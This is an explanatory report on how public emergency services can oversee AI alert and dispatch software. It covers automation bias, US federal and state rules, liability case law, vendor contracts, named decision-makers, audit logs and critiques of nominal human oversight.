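Proving that automation bias affected a particular decision is difficult. If dispatchers sent armed officers in response to 10 percent of harmless pictures when judging alone, and 30 percent when software had flagged the picture, the alert would account for two in three of the needless dispatches that follow it, but nobody could tell from a single dispatch whether it was one of them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* suggests relying on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and the time stamps in the logs. Forty approvals in a row at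 two seconds each, for example, would suggest automation bias.

Unlike employers who use AI to choose job applicants, emergency services can often check later whether the AI was right, for example by finding out whether the patient's heart had stopped. Gunshot alerts are an exception, because police often cannot tell whether anyone fired a gun.

### The American federal rules, and why they stop at city hall

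In the United States, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), also known as memorandum M-25-21, sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its author, Russell Vought, directs the White House budget office. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the memorandum as enacted in its entry *Memo 25-21*.

The memorandum calls AI high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety, with or without human oversight. It presumes that AI is high-impact when used for safety-critical functions of emergency services or, in law enforcement, for the "detection of weapons or violent activity". Unlike this American federal policy, the EU's list does not name weapon detection.

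A federal agency that uses high-impact AI must:

- test it before use, in a way that reflects expected real-world results, even if the vendor withholds the code;
- write an impact assessment, have someone who did not work on the system review it, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk;
- monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

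Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must safely stop using a system that does not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must renew the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it unless the law prevents this.

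In his memorandum, Vought accepts that human approval is sometimes impractical, for example when a safety mechanism has to act at once. ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system run by USGS, a federal agency, fits that description. But the memorandum excludes systems whose behaviour follows only human-defined rules, so ShakeAlert may not count as AI. Its false alert in Nevada shows that rule-based systems can need the same testing as AI.

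The memorandum's requirements do not bind a city call centre, because it is not a federal agency. The definition of an agency even excludes the government of the District of Columbia. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, must follow the memorandum when it uses AI, but the local services it works with do not have to. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a patient could not sue under it. A city could still make the requirements enforceable against a vendor by copying them into its contracts.

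### State law and professional standards

States can regulate their own cities. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires state and local agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system, even when that is obvious. A Texas city that used an automated voice on its non-emergency line would have to tell callers it was AI. Software that advises a human dispatcher probably would not trigger the duty, because the caller is talking to a person. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

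Professional standards fill some of the gaps in the law, but they bind a centre only if a law or contract adopts them. NENA, the American association for 911 services, sets a standard of answering 90 percent of 911 calls within 15 seconds. A centre that answers calls with an automated voice should separately measure how long callers wait for a person. Otherwise, the software could raise the percentage of calls answered on time while people wait just as long for help.

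APCO, an association of public-safety communications officials, helped write a standard for sending burglar and fire alarms directly into dispatch systems. The standard lets the alarm company and the call centre exchange updates about the same incident. A similar link for gun alerts could attach a cancellation to the original record, which the Kenwood dispatcher did not have.

The alarm industry's AVS-01 standard grades burglar alarms by the evidence behind them. The lowest grade means police aren't needed. The grades above it cover, in order, an unexplained alarm, a person whose intentions are unknown, and a confirmed threat to property or life. An unconfirmed image of a gun doesn't clearly fit any grade, but officers would still learn more from a shared scale than from the word "alert".

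The European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* tells call centres to review their practices to comply with the Act.

### Two callers, two answers

When a dispatch goes wrong, an injured person first has to show that the emergency service owed a duty to her in particular. American courts have disagreed about this in very similar cases.

In Warren v. District of Columbia (1981), Washington, D.C.'s appeals court ruled that three women could not sue over the police response to emergency calls from their house, because the police owed their duty to the public as a whole. Two of the women had phoned the police in 1975 because intruders were attacking their housemate. The dispatcher gave the call a lower priority than a crime in progress should have had, and the officers who came left without going in. When the women phoned again, an officer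 told them that help was on the way, but no officers were dispatched. The intruders then held and assaulted all three women for 14 hours.

Amalia DeLong called 911 from a suburb of Buffalo, New York, in 1976 to report a burglar. The call-taker told her help would come right away, but wrote down the wrong house number and assumed she meant a similarly named street in the city. Officers found no such address, and the dispatcher closed the call. The burglar stabbed DeLong to death. In DeLong v. County of Erie (1983), New York's highest court upheld damages of $800,000 against the county and the city because the call-taker's promise had created a special duty to her.

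New York's courts later set four conditions for such a duty. The authority must have promised or begun to act for the person, known that inaction could lead to harm, and had direct contact with them. The person must also have reasonably relied on the promise.

These conditions make it hard to sue over a missed detection. If a smoke camera misses a fire or a sensor fails to detect a gunshot, nobody has phoned or been promised anything. The motorcyclist in the New Orleans example would also have trouble if New York's conditions applied there, because the automated voice reassured a passing driver and the motorcyclist himself had no contact with 911. A patient transferred by a dispatcher to a nurse line has a better case, because she called for help herself and somebody told her what would happen next.

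English courts have treated ambulance services and the police differently when emergency calls are mishandled. In Kent v Griffiths (2000), the Court of Appeal held an ambulance service liable after it accepted a call for a woman with asthma and took about 40 minutes to reach her. But in Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a negligence claim over a woman whose former partner killed her after she called 999. One police force graded her call for an immediate response but passed it to another without mentioning the threat to kill her, and the second force gave it a lower priority. The court allowed a separate human rights claim to continue. If a software error downgraded a call, liability in negligence could likewise depend on whether an ambulance service or the police used the software.

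### Immunity and proof

Even where a duty exists, public immunity can block the claim. Many American states allow people to sue over a mistake in a routine task but not over a policy choice, and many have laws that protect 911 centres unless the mistake was grossly negligent or deliberate. Some also cap damages. A court might therefore reject a challenge to a city's choice of alert threshold but allow a claim that staff ignored a written rule to check for cancellations.

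The claimant must then prove that the error caused the harm. If a centre's alert screen failed and a dispatcher missed a cardiac arrest that the software had flagged, the Copenhagen trial suggests only about a one in four chance that she would have recognised it with a working screen. Civil courts normally require a probability of more than one in two. Better software would make causation easier to prove, because if alerts usually changed dispatchers' minds, a missing alert would probably have made a difference.

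In a needless armed response, the police themselves do the harm, so the legal issue is different. The US Constitution generally gives people no right to protection from private violence, but it protects them from unreasonable searches and force by police. Officers can face a federal claim, though a defence called qualified immunity shields them unless they broke clearly established law. The city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. The Kenwood students' suit may show how courts treat a search that began with a cancelled alert.

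In United States v. Rickmon (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a police stop that followed a ShotSpotter alert. The court also relied on other facts, including 911 calls and a single car leaving the scene, and doubted that one alert alone would have been enough.

### The dispatcher and the vendor

Individual dispatchers seldom pay damages, because employers usually cover ordinary mistakes at work and state immunity laws often protect staff too. A log showing that a dispatcher dismissed a correct alert could still count against the dispatcher or the agency, but it should not decide the case on its own. After questioning the caller again, a dispatcher is usually reasonable to overrule software like Copenhagen's, which was nearly always wrong when it disagreed with dispatchers.

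Vendors do not automatically share a city's immunity, but contracts can limit their liability. Suppose a city pays $150,000 a year for an alert system, the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, and a court orders the city to pay $800,000, as in the DeLong case. The city could recover at most $150,000 from the vendor under that contract, even if the software caused the whole error. The cap generally does not bind the injured person, who did not sign the contract and can sue the vendor directly, as a student wounded at Antioch has done.

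A vendor that is sued will probably argue that its product only supplied information and that a person made the decision. This defence is stronger when the person had time and evidence to check the alert, but weak when the system missed an emergency, because no one received anything to check. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, which affects whether an injured person can win without proving that the vendor was careless.

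The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to that person. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a gun detector that misses one gun is not necessarily defective. If a vendor advertises 97 percent accuracy, a court may hold it to that claim.

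## Keeping a named person in charge inside the agency

A court may take years to decide who was responsible for a bad dispatch, but an agency can settle much of this in advance by writing down who makes each decision and giving that person the means to make it well. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight must be deliberately assigned to particular people who are trained for it.

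### Who may confirm, cancel, override and switch off

The invented city with cameras in its bus stations could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm or cancel an alert | Officer at the security desk | Must look at the live camera or speak to someone at the station |
| Send armed officers | Dispatcher | Needs a confirmed alert or a witness |
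| Override a cancellation | Shift supervisor | Needs new evidence |
| Switch the software off | Shift supervisor, at any hour | Tells the dispatchers and starts the backup watch |
| Switch it on again, or change the threshold | Head of the emergency centre | Gives written reasons after a test |

The staff roster then has to put a name beside each job for every hour of the week, with a deputy.

The software needs limits too. *AllotNet* (2026), which concerns humanitarian aid, gives the rule that the system may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. A call centre could let software move a caller up the queue but never let it end a call or send the caller to a web form. For gun alerts, the worst mistake is a needless armed response, so the software should be allowed to request a check but not to send officers.

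An agency can also make it harder for staff to disagree with the AI in one direction than in the other. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the county's rule that a worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss a case with one of the highest scores. An emergency centre could adopt the same rule for downgrading a call, as long as a supervisor can answer within seconds.

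When two reviewers disagree about an alert, whether one approval is enough should depend on the response it would trigger. Suppose two reviewers each see all 400 of the bus-station alerts, nine of them real, and each approves 90 percent of the real alerts and 10 percent of the false ones. If one approval is enough, about 8.9 real alerts and 74 false ones get through, a precision of 11 percent. If both must approve, about 7.3 real alerts and 3.9 false ones get through, a precision of 65 percent. The earlier break-even precision for sending armed police was 17 to 50 percent, so the city should require both approvals before it sends them. One approval is enough to lock a door or keep watching the live camera.

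These figures assume that the reviewers make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both see the same blurred picture. If the reviewers still disagree after checking, the supervisor decides, and the city needs a default in case she doesn't answer within, say, 30 seconds. For example, officers could wait nearby until she answers.

### What the person deciding must have

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists five things an overseer needs: a clear role, competence, authority, information and accountability. Authority depends on how managers measure work as well as on permission to say no. If managers rank dispatchers by calls handled per hour, a dispatcher who spends a minute checking an alert will look slow, even if the manual allows the check.

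The more alerts arrive, the less time the officer has to check each one. If each alert takes two minutes to check and six arrive per hour at random, about one in five will come while she is still busy with another. At 15 an hour, half will. An agency should set a limit on alerts per hour and decide in advance what happens above it, such as calling in a second officer. Otherwise tired staff will glance at pictures instead of checking them.

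The dispatcher also needs the original picture or recording, because a summary can be wrong. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the British public sector, reports that a social worker used an AI assistant to summarise an assessment, then read the summary and found that it described something completely different. A colleague said the client might otherwise have received the wrong care plan. A dispatcher who sees only the words "gun confirmed" can't notice such a mistake.

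*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training staff with some alerts that the trainer knows are wrong. Such training has a poor record, so an agency should test whether its staff catch more errors afterwards.

### What emergency managers told Aspen Digital

Emergency managers also worry that staff will miss the software's mistakes. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, part of the nonprofit Aspen Institute, held between December 2025 and March 2026. The 49 participants came from 37 government, nonprofit, intergovernmental and academic organisations.

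Many participants doubted the accuracy of current AI models and feared a loss of oversight and weaker human judgment. Some said that they or their staff used chatbots through personal accounts. Managers whose organisations had not approved such tools feared that staff, especially less experienced ones, would miss errors and base decisions on them. Participants also described having to pick out what mattered from large amounts of data, and feared that they would fail to act or act wrongly as a result.

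They were also hopeful and named 40 promising uses, most often making sense of information during a disaster. Under the study's guidance, officials remain accountable for decisions based on AI, and a person should validate its output before anyone acts on it. One official said her city was building dispatch software that would send notifications automatically once a person had approved them.

The participants were not a random sample, and the project exists to encourage responsible adoption of AI, so people who reject it outright may be missing. Most of the discussion was about planning and disaster management, not 911 dispatch. But the study found a practical obstacle to any plan for named decision-makers, which is that many agencies have too few staff. More than half of local emergency management agencies have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff.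 Agencies that small would have to share a reviewer with neighbouring agencies or do without alerts that need review.

### The record of one alert

Suppose the software in the invented city flags a man with an umbrella. The desk officer cancels the alert, but police stop the man anyway. A full record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert number and source | 2291, camera 14, picture taken at 18:02:10 | Do all the reports concern the same event? |
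| Software version and threshold | 4.2, threshold 0.80 | Had anything changed since the last test? |
| Score | 0.83 | Would a higher threshold have prevented the alert? |
| Image or audio | Still picture and 40 seconds of video | What could a careful person have seen? |
| Vendor's reviewer | R7, opened 18:02:19, forwarded 18:02:24 | Did the reviewer have time to check? |
| Agency's reviewer | Officer Lee, opened 18:03:05, cancelled 18:04:40 | Who decided, and how long did it take? |
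| Reason and evidence | Live camera shows an umbrella | Did the second check add anything? |
| Dispatch | 18:03:30, car 12 told to wait two streets away: "possible gun, camera only" | What did the officers know? |
| Cancellation notices | Sent 18:04:41; dispatcher opened it at 18:04:50, car 12 never did | Who still thought the alert was live? |
| Outcome and its source | 18:09, man stopped, umbrella found; body camera | Was the alert real, and how do we know? |

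With this record, a review can trace the error. Officer Lee took 95 seconds and was right. The vendor's reviewer took only five seconds, which the review should question. But the man would not have been stopped if somebody had radioed car 12 in the four minutes after the cancellation. The city should require cars to acknowledge a cancellation and have the dispatcher call any that don't.

If the city had recorded only the alert, the dispatch and the outcome, managers would not see that Lee had decided correctly and might send her for retraining.

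The software should fill in the times automatically, and staff should enter their reasons when they decide, because a reason written after a complaint is much weaker evidence. Since most of the pictures will show innocent people, the city could delete them after a fixed period unless there is a complaint, review or lawsuit. It could keep the other fields for longer.

### What to put in the contract

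The vendor holds much of this record, so the agency needs a contract that gives it:

- every alert, including those the vendor's reviewers discarded, with its picture or recording, score and software version, in a format that other programs can read;
- the right to match alerts with outcomes and apply its own definition of a false alarm;
- 30 days' notice of changes to the software, sensors or reviewers' instructions, time to test them, and the right to return to the earlier version;
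- a report within a day of any serious error, including relevant errors at other customers' sites;
- the right to publish alert counts, error rates and audits without the vendor's approval;
- the right to leave without a penalty if the system meets a stop condition, and to take the records along.

The time limits are suggestions, and urgent security repairs would need a shorter limit. A vendor may reasonably object to publishing sensor locations or another customer's name, but publishing error rates requires neither.

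Greenberg and Anderson list 14 criteria that experts use to judge an AI product, ranked by how often they came up. Performance ranked first, cost second, and the risk of error or misuse eleventh. The experts may still have considered errors important, since the performance criterion covers whether a product has worked in the real world or only in simulations. The criteria also include how easily an agency could change course and whether it could keep working if the technology failed. Buyers should ask about these before signing, when the vendor is still trying to win the sale.

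### Reviews, audits and stop conditions

Someone other than the officer who checks alerts also has to watch for patterns in them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the whole system performs over time, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. In the invented city, the desk officer would check each alert as it arrived, an analyst would study the records each month, and an auditor from outside the emergency centre would check whether the staff and the vendor followed the rules.

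Every needless armed response, known missed detection and overridden cancellation should trigger a review, led by someone who neither handled the alert nor chose the product. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes a table for crisis technology that links each action to the engineers, operators, commanders and organisations behind it. In the umbrella case, the table would list the designer who let a cancellation go unread and the manager who had no rule for following it up, as well as the officers who stopped the man.

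Regular audits should also sample alerts that caused no trouble, including those where everyone agreed with the software. If managers examine only the overrides, staff will learn that agreeing is the safer choice.

Some agencies already do parts of this. New Orleans has reviewed its automated crash calls, and USGS has published summaries of ShakeAlert's performance. Allegheny County disclosed that a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores, and the county let researchers study the consequences. De-Arteaga and colleagues say such faults are common but organisations rarely disclose them.

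Stop conditions work only if somebody has to act on them. When the system meets one, the city could require the head of the centre either to switch it off or to publish a signed reason for keeping it on. The main review should finish well before the contract comes up for renewal, so that nobody can say, as New York's police did, that there is no time for a review.

Public disclosure can begin before the purchase. Under a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before city departments use a surveillance technology, they must publish a report on its uses, effects and governance, discuss it at an open council meeting and get the council's approval. After launch, a monthly table of alerts, cancellations, overrides, needless responses and known misses would let residents see whether the system performs as promised.

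This paperwork can become what *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) calls "oversight theatre", in which agendas and inspection records satisfy a regulator without changing what the system does.

### When the human check is only nominal

A bad arrangement can harm the person it puts in charge. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses that term for people who take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas these people protect the technology by absorbing the blame.

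One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, so they wrongly inferred its level from another tank, which had stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early headlines blamed human error. A dispatcher with ten seconds, one blurred picture and a "confirm" button could be blamed in the same way.

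In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that most research shows people can't do the checking these policies expect. Agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. The promise of a human check also makes it easier to adopt a bad system and to blame front-line workers when it fails. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) also object to using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe.

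Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective should have looked for other evidence, but the leaders who supplied such an unreliable tool had even more reason to require that evidence.

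The argument about checking is weaker when the reviewer has evidence that the software lacks. An officer who can switch to a live camera, or a call-taker who can ask another question, doesn't have to make better predictions than the software from the same data. The argument still applies fully when the reviewer sees only the image that the software has already assessed.

Allegheny County provides evidence that people can catch software errors in real work. The county's software, trained on past cases, scored each report from 1 to 20, but a fault made some scores too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those scored too low and around 30 percent of the others. Among the investigated cases, the county offered services in more than half of those scored too low and 15 percent of the others,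 which suggests that the workers had chosen well.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the cases that the software had wrongly put in the group needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, compared with about 45 percent of all cases. Some of the misplaced cases may have deserved investigation anyway, because most of the scoring errors were small.

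De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the workers' access to the original data, the time they had to inspect it and their experience of deciding without a score, though the study couldn't test which of these mattered. Dispatchers have less time, and future ones may have less of that experience. In the opinion article *Governing AI in emergency communications*, Ramos, a California police chief, suggests that dispatchers could become supervisors of software that handles routine tasks. If so, they should regularly take calls without it, or they may lack the skill to notice when it is wrong.

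How responsible people feel can also depend on how many actions the software lets them choose from. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action. Software left six, four, two or one of the six actions available. People with only one action felt less responsible for a crash than those with more, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

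The people with one option also made the best decisions, because the software had removed all the wrong ones, which real software won't always do. A dispatcher therefore needs at least two workable choices, such as sending officers to the door or having them wait nearby during a check. The participants were not trained supervisors, and feeling responsible doesn't guarantee that a person will catch an error.

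Green wants agencies to test people and software together before adopting the software, and to justify the purchase to an elected body or the public. He adds that even perfect checking can't justify a system that violates people's rights. For a gun detector, the city could put known false alerts and recordings of a training pistol into the desk officers' queue, and block these test alerts from reaching dispatchers. It should compare quiet shifts with busy ones, and officers who have the live camera with officers who have only the still picture. If officers cancel 18 of 20 planted false alerts, their true cancellation rate could be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent, so the city would need several months of results.

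The city should also look at what its incident reviews changed. If a year of reviews led to retraining and discipline for dispatchers, but never to a new threshold, more staff or a claim against the vendor, the dispatchers are probably taking the blame for failures they had little control over.
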